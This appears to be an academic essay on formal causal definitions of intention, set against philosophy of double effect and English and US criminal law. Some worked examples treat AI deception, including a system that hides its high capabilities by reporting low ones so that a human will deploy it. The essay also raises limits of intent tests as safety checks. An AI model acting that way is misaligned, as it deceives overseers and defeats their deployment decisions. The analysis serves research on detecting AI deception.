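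If the alternative is always showing drama, the minimal set contains only the setting where the user prefers comedy, since a user who prefers drama would have watched the drama anyway. If the alternative is always showing comedy, the minimal set contains only the setting where she prefers drama. If the reference set includes both alternatives, the system intentionally causes the user to watch in both settings.

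For the user's anxiety, this definition gives the same results as the definition of intention to affect. The system intentionally causes the anxiety only if addictive content works by making people anxious.

Ward and colleagues explain the verdict by saying that any alternative policy would be just as good if the user were certain to watch. This explains why the inequality holds but not why minimality does. The policy of matching the user's preference scores 1 with nothing guaranteed, so if it is the only alternative, the system intentionally causes nothing. If the reference set also contains "always show drama", the intention can remain, provided that condition 3 concerns the same alternative as condition 2, which the wording leaves unclear.

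### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues find two faults in the definition of intention to bring about. Under this definition, an agent can intend to bring about an outcome it cannot influence, and it can fail to intend the outcome that was evidently its reason for acting. They show both faults with an example in which a recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender more utility than anything it can do itself.

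They give no numbers, so suppose the user prefers comedy with probability 0.4, prefers drama with probability 0.4 and is asleep with probability 0.2. The variable *H* now has three values: "watch" (worth 1), "not watch" (worth 0) and "asleep" (worth 2). The recommendation does not affect whether she is asleep. Showing addictive content is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and always showing drama is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8.

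Under the older definition, the system intends to affect *H*, because guaranteeing *H* in every setting raises the alternative from 0.8 to 1.2. Fixing *H* at "watch" in every setting gives an average utility of 1, and fixing it at "asleep" gives 2. The definition counts only the value with the highest average utility, so the system intends to bring about sleep, which it cannot influence, and not watching, which is the only outcome it achieves.

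Definition 6 gives the opposite answer in both cases. Guaranteeing that comedy fans watch is enough to raise "always show drama" to 1.2. Guaranteeing sleep when the user is asleep adds nothing, because she would have been asleep under any policy. If "always show comedy" is added as an alternative, the system intentionally causes watching in both settings where the user is awake, and it intentionally causes nothing in the setting where she is asleep.

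How badly the older definition fails depends on details of the model. If sleep is worth only 1, "watch" and "asleep" tie for the best value and both count as intended, so only the first fault remains. If *H* has no separate value for sleep and counts a sleeping user as watching, the older definition correctly implies that the system intends to bring about watching. It still cannot exclude the nights when the user is asleep, because it defines intention over values, not settings.

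Dropping the search for the best value also helps in the case of a doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer. Suppose the operation leads to a cure worth 100 with probability 0.3, to a ten-year remission worth 40 with probability 0.3, and otherwise to death, which is worth 0 and is certain without surgery. Operating itself subtracts 1, so its expected value is 30 + 12 − 1 = 41. Not operating would be worth only 30 if the cures were guaranteed in the settings where they occur, but 42 if the remissions were guaranteed as well. The doctor therefore intentionally causes the remission in the settings where it occurs, whereas under the older definition only the cure would count as intended. Where the operation fails, the patient would have died anyway, so the doctor does not intentionally cause the death.

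A drawback of this change is that intentionally causing applies to one setting at a time, whereas intention to bring about describes what an agent was aiming at before anything happened. If the operation fails, the doctor has intentionally caused nothing in that setting. To find out what the doctor was aiming at, we have to look at the settings in which the operation would have succeeded.

### Causes and backup causes

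Ward and colleagues want agents to intend only what they believe they can influence. Their Theorem 7 (numbered 10 in the conference version) states that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own causal model. Their proof checks the three conditions for an actual cause:

- The decision and the outcome both occur in the setting *e*.
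- The outcome would have been different in *e* under the alternative policy. Otherwise, guaranteeing it there would change nothing, and a minimal set of settings would not contain *e*.
- The decision is a single variable, so the cause has no unnecessary parts.

It follows from Ward and colleagues' definition that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where that outcome is the same under every policy. This is why the recommender does not intentionally cause the outcome for the sleeping user.

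The second step of the proof establishes more than actual causation requires. An event can be an actual cause even when a backup would have produced the same outcome. For example, Suzy's throw is an actual cause even if Billy stands ready to throw his own rock. When only one outcome is involved, Definition 6 excludes such cases, just as it excludes cases where a signal never arrived.

That is hard to accept in a case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss. Black wants Smith dead and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith. If Jones doesn't, Black will persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons Smith of his own accord, and Smith dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that the poisoning is an actual cause of the death and think it reasonable to assume that Jones intended to kill Smith.

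Suppose that Smith's death gives Jones a utility of 1, that poisoning him subtracts 0.1, and that Jones thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone like Black would bring the death about anyway. Poisoning Smith then has an expected utility of 0.9, and doing nothing has 0.1. Guaranteeing the death in the settings without Black raises the expected utility of doing nothing to 1, and also guaranteeing it in the settings with Black adds nothing. So if Black really is waiting, the definition implies that Jones does not intentionally cause the death, although he used the poison in order to kill Smith and it did kill him. If the possibility had never occurred to Jones, his model would contain no settings with a backup, and the definition would count him as causing the death intentionally. A suspicion that did not affect what Jones did should not affect whether he caused the death intentionally.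 A defender of the definition can reply that Jones's policy still intentionally causes the death in 90 per cent of cases by his own estimate, so his aim is easy to find, but the verdict on the actual killing is still wrong.

The corollary itself fails when a backup cause is present and the agent wants two things. Suppose Suzy wants the bottle to break and wants Billy not to throw, and each adds 1 to her utility. Throwing lowers her utility by 0.5. Billy throws exactly if she does not, so the bottle breaks either way. Her utility from throwing is 1.5, and the table shows her utility from holding back.

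| Guaranteed outcomes | What happens if Suzy does not throw | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | Billy throws, bottle breaks | 1 |
| bottle breaks | Billy throws, bottle breaks | 1 |
| Billy does not throw | bottle stays whole | 1 |
| both | bottle breaks, Billy does not throw | 2 |

Only the pair is enough, so it is minimal and Suzy intentionally causes the bottle to break. But the bottle would have broken under both of her policies, and the corollary rules out intentionally causing an outcome in that case. The verdict is sensible, since her throw breaks the bottle once Billy stands down. The mistake is in the proof, which compares the two policies without holding anything else fixed.

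The theorem holds with a small repair. If *e* belongs to a minimal set of settings for an outcome, that outcome must differ under the alternative policy when the other guaranteed outcomes keep their actual values in *e*. The definition of an actual cause allows variables to be held fixed in this way, so Suzy's throw still qualifies as one. The corollary then needs the stronger premise that no policy could change the outcome in that setting, even with other variables held at their actual values, which is still true in the sleeping user example.

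### An outcome the agent could have done without

Minimality over settings can also exclude outcomes that the agent wanted and caused. The following example applies Definition 6 but does not come from Ward and colleagues. An action lowers the agent's utility by 0.5 and produces an outcome that adds 1. There are two settings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent cannot observe which one it is in. The action produces the outcome in both, so acting yields 0.5, while the only alternative, doing nothing, yields 0.

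| Outcome guaranteed in | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|
| neither setting | 0 |
| the unlikely setting | 0.1 |
| the likely setting | 0.9 |
| both settings | 1 |

Guaranteeing the outcome in the likely setting is enough, since 0.9 exceeds 0.5. Guaranteeing it only in the unlikely setting is not enough, and the set containing both settings is not minimal. The agent therefore intentionally causes the outcome in the likely setting but not in the unlikely one, even though its action, the action's cost and its desire for the outcome are the same in both.

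This result does not match how we ordinarily talk about intention. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing which form of a disease the patient has, we would not ordinarily say that the doctor intends to cure the patient only if the patient has the more common form. One can defend the result on the grounds that Definition 6 is meant to identify the reasons behind a policy, and the agent would have acted even if the outcome had been impossible in the unlikely setting. Someone who would have given to charity just to help people might likewise regard the tax deduction as a bonus. But the deduction is a different outcome from the help, whereas here there is only one outcome, and the agent does not know which setting it is in.

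Irrelevant details of the model can reverse this result, which is a stronger reason to call it a defect. Adding a fair coin that affects nothing and that the agent does not see produces four settings, with probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. Guaranteeing the outcome in one likely and one unlikely setting makes doing nothing worth exactly 0.5, which is just enough, and neither setting is enough alone. Each unlikely setting now belongs to a minimal set, so the agent counts as intentionally causing the outcome there. If a lottery with three equally likely results replaces the coin, guaranteeing the outcome in two likely settings is enough (0.6), but guaranteeing it in one likely setting and all the unlikely ones is not (0.4). The unlikely settings then belong to no minimal set, so the agent again does not count as intentionally causing the outcome in them.

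The examples of the spy and the recommender do not reveal the problem, because acting does not lower either agent's utility. The alternative policy then becomes as good as the chosen one only when the guarantee covers every setting in which the two lead to different results. When acting does lower utility, a guarantee that covers fewer settings can be enough. If operating lowered the doctor's utility by 20 instead of 1, it would be worth 22 overall. Guaranteeing the cures alone would make not operating worth 30, so the doctor would no longer intentionally cause the ten-year remission.

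The definition works better for an agent that can observe the setting, provided that the reference set includes the policy of acting only in the likely setting. That policy is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Guaranteeing the outcome in the unlikely setting raises this to 0.55, so the outcome there counts as intended. For agents that cannot observe the setting, the defect matters most when judging a single incident, which may have happened under unusual conditions.

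The same weakness affects another claim by Ward and colleagues, that an agent who intends to affect a variable always intentionally causes at least one of its outcomes. The claim is true when the agent's minimal set contains only that variable. Guaranteeing the variable in all settings satisfies the inequality, and we can then remove settings until none is superfluous. At least one setting must remain, because guaranteeing the variable in no settings does not satisfy the inequality.

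With two variables the claim can fail. Suppose an action reduces utility by 1 but brings a certain bonus of 2 and a gamble that wins 10 or loses 4 with equal probability. The action is worth 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. Doing nothing is worth 2 if the bonus is guaranteed, 3 if the gamble's result is guaranteed, and 5 if both are. Only guaranteeing both makes doing nothing at least as good as acting, so the agent intends to affect both variables. But Definition 6 allows the win to be guaranteed without the loss, which alone makes doing nothing worth 5. No combination without the win makes it worth at least 4, so the bonus belongs to no minimal set, and the agent does not intentionally cause it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention to affect avoids this because a variable's good and bad values must be guaranteed together.

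### Several decisions and several agents

Ward and colleagues' definition covers models with one decision, and they leave models with several decisions for future work. This restriction matters mainly when someone wants to assess a single step of a long task, or when other agents also make choices.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, had already extended the older definition, intention to bring about, to causal models with multiple agents and decisions. They judge one decision at a time and take the agents' policies as given. In their example, one robot moves quickly, and a second robot sees this and starts to patrol, which can obstruct the first. The second robot does not intend the obstruction, because guaranteeing its own utility alone would remove its reason to patrol. The extension still requires an intended value to be the best one possible,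 so it keeps the problem of the sleeping user. It also assumes that all agents know the structure of the game. Hammond and colleagues think this objective view may suit an arbiter or system designer who has to assess intentions from outside.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a forerunner of Definition 6 in games with two agents. In one game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and a second agent wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The second agent sees whether the signaller defends or retreats, but not whether it is strong. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the second agent attacks only if the signaller retreats.

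Always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The honest policy of retreating when weak is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, but it would be worth 3 if the signaller were guaranteed not to be attacked when weak. A strong signaller escapes attack under either policy, so by Definition 6 the signaller intentionally prevents an attack only when it is weak, which is also when its defence misleads the other agent. Sahbane and colleagues hold the second agent's policy fixed throughout. They argue that the signaller can rarely gain from deception in their games, so believing the signal remains the second agent's best policy.

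An agent can also be wrong about the game itself. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) represents agents who disagree about which game they are playing and about one another's beliefs. A definition of intention for games could use such models to represent an agent's subjective beliefs. In the paper's example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports either high or low capabilities to a human. It gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human can see its capabilities and deploys it only if the report is true. The system wrongly believes that the human sees only the report and deploys systems that report low capabilities, so it always reports low.

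Definition 6 gives different results for the two models if the human's policy is held fixed in each. In the system's own model, always reporting low is worth 1 and honesty is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If deployment were guaranteed when the system's capabilities are high, honesty would also be worth 1, so the system hides its capabilities in order to get the human to deploy it. In the true model, always reporting low is worth 0.8 and honesty is worth 1. Honesty is already better without any guarantee, so an observer who applied the definition to the true model would find that the system intentionally causes nothing.

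## How the choice of alternatives and variables changes the verdict

Anyone who applies these definitions must choose which alternatives to compare with the agent's decision and which variables to use to describe its effects. The agent's behaviour does not settle either choice, and changing either can make an intended effect count as incidental, even if the agent behaves the same way.

### Which alternatives to compare

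Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who gains 1 unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports and loses 1 for running either of two programmes. Programme 1 supports five schools and four clinics, and programme 2 supports two schools and five clinics. His utility is therefore 8 from programme 1, 6 from programme 2 and 0 from doing nothing. Daniel chooses programme 1, presumably for the sake of both the schools and the clinics.

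The definition of intention to affect agrees if the only alternative is doing nothing. Doing nothing is worth 5 if the five schools are guaranteed and 4 if the four clinics are. Only guaranteeing both, which makes it worth 9, removes his reason to act. But if the reference set also contains programme 2, the clinics no longer count as intended. Guaranteeing five schools makes programme 2 worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is enough to remove his reason to act, while guaranteeing four clinics makes it worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5.

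A larger reference set can also add intentions. In another of their examples, someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. He assigns a utility of 10 to each life saved, −1 to carrying out either rescue, and −10.5 to ruining his new shoes, which would happen if he saved Tom and Jim. He saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends only to affect whether George lives. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he intends to affect his shoes as well, because that rescue would be worth 19 if the shoes were sure to survive.

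A third agent chooses between two jobs that pay the same wage, which is worth 5 to him. The first job would also impress his girlfriend (3), and the second would please his parents (2). Working at either job subtracts 1. He takes the first job.

| What the agent does | Alternative | What he intends to affect |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel funds programme 1 (8) | doing nothing (0) | the schools and the clinics |
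| Daniel funds programme 1 (8) | programme 2 (6) | the schools |
| The rescuer saves George (9) | doing nothing (0) | whether George lives |
| The rescuer saves George (9) | saving Tom and Jim (8.5) | whether George lives, and his shoes |
| The job-seeker takes the first job (7) | no job (0) | his wage and his girlfriend's opinion |
| The job-seeker takes the first job (7) | the second job (6) | his girlfriend's opinion |

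In each case, a reference set with both alternatives gives the same result as the second row of the pair.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call it problematic that Daniel should intend to support only schools, and they avoid this result by comparing his choice with doing nothing. The schools-only result still makes sense as an answer to the narrower question of why he chose programme 1 over programme 2. The clinics cannot explain that preference, because programme 2 would have supported more of them, but they do help explain why he gave anything at all. On this view, a statement about what Daniel intended is incomplete until it names the alternative to his choice, and the problem arises when someone wants a single answer for all alternatives.

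For the reference set, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest a default action, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expects, possibly together with what society regards as the moral choice. A default doesn't help when the agent takes it, because the reference set must exclude the chosen action. If the set included the moral choice, whether the rescuer intended to spare his shoes would depend on other people's view of what he ought to have done, even if saving Tom and Jim never crossed his mind. Anyone who then judged him by his intention would be relying on that moral view twice.

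### Ties

Suppose a third programme copies programme 1 under another name and is also worth 8. With this copy in the reference set, Daniel could switch to it without loss even if nothing were guaranteed, so by the definition he gives away his money without intending to affect anything. Near-copies are hard to avoid with a language model because it can usually word the same answer in many equally good ways.

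If the alternative had to become strictly better than the chosen action, the copy would no longer cause a problem, but the recommender system would no longer count as intending users to watch. Doing nothing passes the strict test once both the schools and the clinics are guaranteed (9 against 8), but only because it avoids the cost of running a programme. The recommender saves nothing by showing one video rather than another, so guaranteeing that users watch makes "always show drama" exactly as good as addictive content, never better.

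A better solution is to test the smaller sets only with the alternative policy that satisfied the inequality. The wording of Ward and colleagues' definition does not settle this, but their appendix supports it. The appendix defines intention to influence "w.r.t." one alternative policy, and its proofs use the same alternative throughout. On this reading, the copy cannot interfere with the comparison between programme 1 and doing nothing, and programme 2 no longer hides the clinics. A tie then removes all of Daniel's intentions only if the reference set contains nothing else.

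However, this reading makes the definition sensitive to absurd alternatives. Suppose the job-seeker could also take a job at the same wage in which he would lose a leg, and that losing the leg has a utility of −50. This job has a total utility of 5 − 50 − 1 = −46. Guaranteeing his leg raises this to 4, and guaranteeing his girlfriend's good opinion raises it to −43, but guaranteeing both raises it to 7, which equals the utility of the first job. Under this reading, he therefore took the first job partly to keep his leg. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, which always uses the best alternative in the set, avoids this result as long as the set also contains the second job. A modeller who adopts this reading instead has to exclude options that the agent would never have considered.

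### A default for a system that answers questions

Doing nothing is a natural default for a philanthropist, but it is less clear what doing nothing would mean for a chatbot or a recommender. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) face the same problem in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* when they consider how a user's preferences would have developed without a recommender. They ask whether its absence would mean random recommendations, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

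The alternative to a chatbot's reply could be silence, a refusal or a typical answer. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly and praises the user for asking it. It gets 4 if she learns the answer and 2 if she feels flattered, and loses 1 for the extra words, so its reply scores 5. Silence would score 0, a refusal would score −2 because it annoys her, and a typical answer, which is correct but contains no praise, would score 4.

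| Alternative | Utility | What the chatbot intends |
|---|---|---|
| silence | 0 | that she learns the answer and feels flattered |
| refusal | −2 | that she learns the answer, feels flattered and is not annoyed |
| plain correct answer | 4 | that she feels flattered |

If the alternative is silence, the effects that any competent answer would have had count as intended. Silence is also an odd alternative for a system that always replies, since Ward and colleagues' reference set consists of policies the agent could have followed instead. Refusal is more realistic because many chatbots do refuse requests, but a refusal has effects of its own, and avoiding them then counts as one of the chatbot's aims.

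Comparing a reply with a typical answer isolates what is peculiar to the reply, which is what an auditor looking for flattery or manipulation needs. But if this chatbot praises every question, its own typical answer also contains praise. Both replies then score 5, and under the definition the chatbot intends nothing. An auditor who suspects a habit should therefore take the typical answer from another source, such as a different system or a human expert, and report that answer along with the verdict. An aim to inform people disappears when the alternative is a plain correct answer, so testing for that aim requires a different alternative.

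### One event or two

The choice of variables matters most when two effects are close together. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the "loop" version, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people, who survive only because the man's body stops the trolley. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, people typically consider pulling the lever less permissible in this version.

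They model the loop with three variables: whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies and whether the trolley stops in time. Hitting him both kills him and stops the trolley. If, for example, saving the five is worth 50, the man's death −10 and the effort of pulling the lever −1, then pulling it is worth 39 and leaving it alone is worth 0.

- If the trolley is sure to hit the man anyway, leaving the lever alone is worth 50 − 10 = 40. The bystander intends to hit him.
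- If the man is sure to die anyway, but without being hit, the trolley does not stop and leaving the lever alone is worth −10. The bystander does not intend his death.

A model can instead merge hitting and death into one variable, so that the man's death stops the trolley. If his death were guaranteed, leaving the lever alone would be worth 40, so the bystander counts as intending to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the merged model suits a bystander who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

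Philosophers who discuss the doctrine of double effect call this difficulty the problem of closeness. In *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, Delaney explains that what looks like an intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one. *Plans and their Accomplishment* recounts Jonathan Bennett's example, the first in a long line of such cases. A bomber who wants to terrorise a population needs the civilians only to seem dead, so he can apparently say that he does not intend them to die. The simple reply is that he makes them seem dead by killing them. The paper accepts this reply for Bennett's case but warns that it will not answer more sophisticated ones.

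The causal test supports the simple reply. In the model's equations, the enemy loses heart if the civilians die, whatever kills them. If they were going to die anyway, the bomber would have no reason to drop the bomb. In the loop, by contrast, the man's death would not stop the trolley unless his body were in its way. So the bomber intends the civilians' deaths, but the bystander does not intend the man's death, though both harms are equally close to the means.

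This has a consequence that many defenders of double effect would reject. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a person whose only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would say that she can intend merely to incapacitate the attacker. The paper calls this quite plausible, but points out that anyone who thinks the bomber kills as a means of making people appear dead may have to say that she kills as a means of incapacitating. By the causal test she does, because she would not need to fire if the attacker were about to drop dead anyway.

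This result shows a weakness in testing by guarantee: an incidental effect can pass the test just because it could have served as a substitute. The burns stop the attacker whether or not they kill him, but his death would also have stopped him. Similarly, suppose that when Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, the local newspaper reports the fire, and a kind reader would pay him the same sum if the insurer did not. Guaranteeing the newspaper story would guarantee Bob his money, so by both definitions he intends the story, although it never earned him anything.

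A rival test by the legal philosopher Antony Duff avoids this. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) reports that, under Duff's test, an agent intends an effect if she believes when she acts that the action will have failed unless the effect occurs. The action has not failed if the attacker lives but cannot attack, if no newspaper mentions the fire, or if the man on the loop survives the collision, so the test does not count the deaths or the newspaper report as intended. But it also implies that Bennett's bomber does not intend to kill the civilians, since a raid after which they only seemed dead would have succeeded.

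Some philosophers accept such narrow verdicts. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that a person intends only her end and the means that her plan requires. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade plans to absorb the blast with his body. His death is not part of the plan, even if it is certain and causally inseparable from what he does. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) uses logic to reach a similar position, that an agent who knows two outcomes are equivalent can intend one without intending the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an objection from Shelly Kagan. If someone shoved another soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that he intended the harm. The causal test gives the same answer in both cases because the equations are the same, with the soldier's body, not his death, shielding the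 others.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, keeps the narrow verdict and changes the moral rule. His version of the doctrine counts against any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect someone and this will bring harm, whether or not the agent intends the harm. A causal model can easily express this rule as a check for an intended variable that describes something happening to a person and leads to harm. Hitting the man is such a variable in the loop case, but the ordinary trolley problem has none, because the five would be safe even if the side track were empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, lethal self-defence and throwing oneself on a grenade may also fall under this stricter rule, so their permissibility needs another explanation.

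One can also insist that some effects are too close to separate. *Quinn on Double Effect*, by Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, opens with a Talmudic saying that you cannot cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death. In a causal model, treating two effects as inseparable amounts to merging their variables, which requires a rule for when to merge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution of the problem of closeness has emerged.

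### An end that comes with the means

Variables can create problems even when nobody disputes which events are distinct. In an example that Sander Beckers suggested to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student can study for an exam, which lowers her utility by 1. Studying brings good grades, which add 10, and good grades bring a job, which adds another 10. The net gain is 19, and either benefit alone would have been reason enough to study. Intuitively, she intends both.

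By the definition, she intends only the grades. Guaranteeing the job without the grades makes not studying worth 10, which is too little. Guaranteeing the grades makes not studying worth 20, because the job follows from them. Guaranteeing both also gives 20, but that pair is not minimal.

Under the definition, she does not intend the job because she also values the grades themselves. If she valued grades only as a route to the job, studying would be worth 9 and guaranteeing the job would make not studying worth 10, so she would intend the job. She stops intending it as soon as the grades are worth more to her than the effort of studying. Similarly, if an AI recommender is rewarded for a click and again for the purchase that the click leads to, the definition can imply that it does not intend the purchase.

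Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's remedy is to add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. The first 10 units of utility now come from this feeling instead of the grades. Guaranteeing the feeling or the job alone gives 10, guaranteeing both gives 20, and the pair is minimal, so she intends the job. But the remedy works only if she values the feeling. If a student cares about the grades themselves, there is no such variable to add, and the definition still counts her job as unintended.

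Ward and colleagues' definition inherits the problem. The example has only one setting, so guaranteeing an outcome in some settings is the same as guaranteeing it outright, and the sums do not change. The definition also inherits a strange way to avoid the problem, which is to add a ten-sided die that affects nothing and that the student never sees. Guaranteeing the grades on nine faces and the job on the tenth makes not studying worth 18 + 1 = 19, the same as studying, and removing any part of this guarantee makes not studying worth less. The job now belongs to a minimal set, so the student intentionally causes it when the tenth face comes up. Since the job could be guaranteed on any face instead, she intentionally causes it in every setting.

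The coffee-fetching robot shows when the test classifies means and ends correctly. Ward and colleagues adopt Ashton's requirement that an agent who intends a result also intends the steps necessary for it. Suppose the coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility and each of three steps (getting beans, operating the machine, staying switched on) subtracts 1, so the plan has a utility of 7. The robot then intends the coffee and all three steps, as it should, even if its only alternative is to do nothing. Guaranteeing the coffee would raise the utility of doing nothing to 10. Guaranteeing all three steps would do the same, because together they produce the coffee, but guaranteeing only two would not.

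The robot would still intend the coffee if it also enjoyed operating the machine. Suppose that enjoyment adds 10, making the plan worth 17. If use of the machine is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth only 10, because without beans there is no coffee, so the coffee has to be guaranteed as well. The student's job does not need to be guaranteed separately, because her grades secure it without further help. The definitions are therefore safest for means that the agent does not value in themselves, or that need other steps to reach the end.

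### Arguing over models

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that intention, like causation and blame, depends on the model, and that people may disagree about which model is right. They therefore do not regard these reversals as refutations. This dependence on the model was already familiar for causation. *Causes and Explanations*, which defines actual cause using structural models, acknowledges that the choice of variables is ultimately subjective and depends partly on the model's purpose.

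The choice of variables is subjective, but it need not be arbitrary. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, point out that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct. They also want a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes to be able to defend her model, and her opponent to know what counts as a fair objection to it. One such objection is that the model lacks a variable that distinguishes the rival accounts. For example, the side on which a bullet entered can show whose shot killed the victim. Another is that a variable has too few values. If a gentle push sets off an alarm but only a hard push opens the door, "pushed or not" is too coarse. A third is that two variables are logically related. Martha cannot say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so it makes no sense to hold the loud "hello" fixed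 while removing the "hello" itself.

These rules favour the model of the loop that separates hitting from death. A man can be hit and survive, so the two events are not logically related, and the merged variable has no value for that case. The rules also allow a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, since a student can get good grades without feeling it. They would not allow separate variables for killing someone and that person's death, because killing someone entails their death.

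Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest checking whether the verdict stops changing as the modeller adds variables. For actual causes, Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proved that adding variables can make an event alternate between cause and non-cause infinitely often, even if the relations between the original variables stay the same. He also proved that if the definition takes into account how normal each possibility is, an added variable can turn a cause into a non-cause but never the reverse. Intention to affect lacks this one-way stability in the student's case, because the extra variable turned an unintended job into an intended one, although her utility stayed the same in every situation that could actually arise.

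When the agent is a person, the argument can appeal to the agent's own point of view. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do this when they ask whether the bystander can imagine hitting without killing. For a trained network, the equivalent question would be whether it represents the two events separately. Carroll and colleagues say that it can be ambiguous or counterintuitive which nodes belong in a diagram of an AI system, and they suggest that interpretability tools, which examine a network's internals, may help. They cite capture-the-flag agents whose activations track the flag's status, and language models that learned to model a game board from transcripts of moves alone. They also warn that a system may divide up the world differently from us, and that reliably translating its concepts into ours may be infeasible or even impossible.

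A pattern in the network that tracks the man's death would not be enough to justify a separate variable for it, because the network might represent his death without using that information. Better evidence would come from altering that pattern while leaving the pattern for the collision unchanged. If the network then treated the case as one where the trolley hits the man and he lives, two variables would be right. If nobody could alter one pattern without altering the other, a single variable would fit better. This test would still not settle the student's problem, which is whether the agent values the grades or the feeling that comes with them. If the two always occurred together in training, the network may never have had to value one rather than the other.

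The criterion is also awkward to use as a safety check, because the better a system understands what it is doing, the fewer of the resulting harms it may count as intending. A crude network with only one variable for being hit and killed intends whatever that variable stands for, and the observer decides whether to translate it as "hit" or "killed". A more capable network that has separate variables for the two and pulls the same lever does not intend the man's death.

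## Foreseen side effects in law and ordinary judgement

Under the counterfactual definitions, an agent can know that its action will kill someone and still not intend the death. Ward and colleagues accept this and say that their definition captures what lawyers call direct intent, which covers only outcomes that the agent wants. Criminal law also covers serious harms that the offender foresaw but did not want, because these would otherwise go unpunished.

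### Why the law counts some side effects as intended

*Reform of Offences against the Person* (Law Commission, 2015) gives the example of a plane owner who plants a bomb to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. If murder required direct intent, he could truthfully reply that he only wanted the money. Ashton points out that anyone accused of a crime could then claim that the criminal outcome was just a side effect. English law therefore also recognises oblique intent, which covers unwanted side effects that the agent knew were virtually certain.

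The leading case is *R v Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. Woollin had thrown his baby son onto a hard surface in anger, and the child died. He said he had not intended the death. The trial judge had told the jury that it was enough for Woollin to have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords thought this too wide and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. The direction they approved allows jurors to find intention only if they are sure that death or serious bodily harm was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

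The *Woollin* direction sets out when jurors may not find intention, but it does not require them to find it in every other case. A published case summary, *Regina v Woollin*, describes the ruling more broadly and treats foreseen, virtually certain consequences as intended. Parliament has not enacted a general definition of intention. The Law Commission is reviewing homicide law, but its *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) did not yet propose reforms.

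The US Model Penal Code, which many states have adopted at least in part, names the two states of mind separately. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their conscious object, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. If his bomb is reliable, the plane owner purposely obtains the payout and knowingly kills the passengers. English law, by contrast, can call both effects intended.

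The English usage is not evidence that the deaths were part of the owner's reason for acting. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never simply described a person's mental states. Courts infer it, impute it and sometimes invent it, because they use it to allocate blame and manage risk. A court can have good reason to treat a foreseen death like an intended one even if the two differ psychologically.

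For some offences, it would be a mistake to count foreseen side effects as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) discusses spoofing, which means misleading other traders in a financial market by placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled. An honest trading program may also cancel nearly all its orders as prices move, and may predict that it will. If foreseeing the cancellations were enough for intent, every such program would be spoofing. The offence depends on the trader's purpose, so a regulator needs the narrower concept of intent that the counterfactual definitions try to capture.

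### The bomber's intentions, calculated

Ashton assigns a utility of 100 to the payout, 1 to shopping and a negative number *k* to the deaths, so planting a reliable bomb has a utility of 100 + *k*, or 90 if *k* is −10. The table applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention to affect, with shopping as the only alternative.

| Guaranteed outcome | Utility of shopping | If *k* = −10 |
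|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| deaths | 1 + *k* | −9 |
| payout | 101 | 101 |
| explosion | 101 + *k* | 91 |
| payout and deaths | 101 + *k* | 91 |

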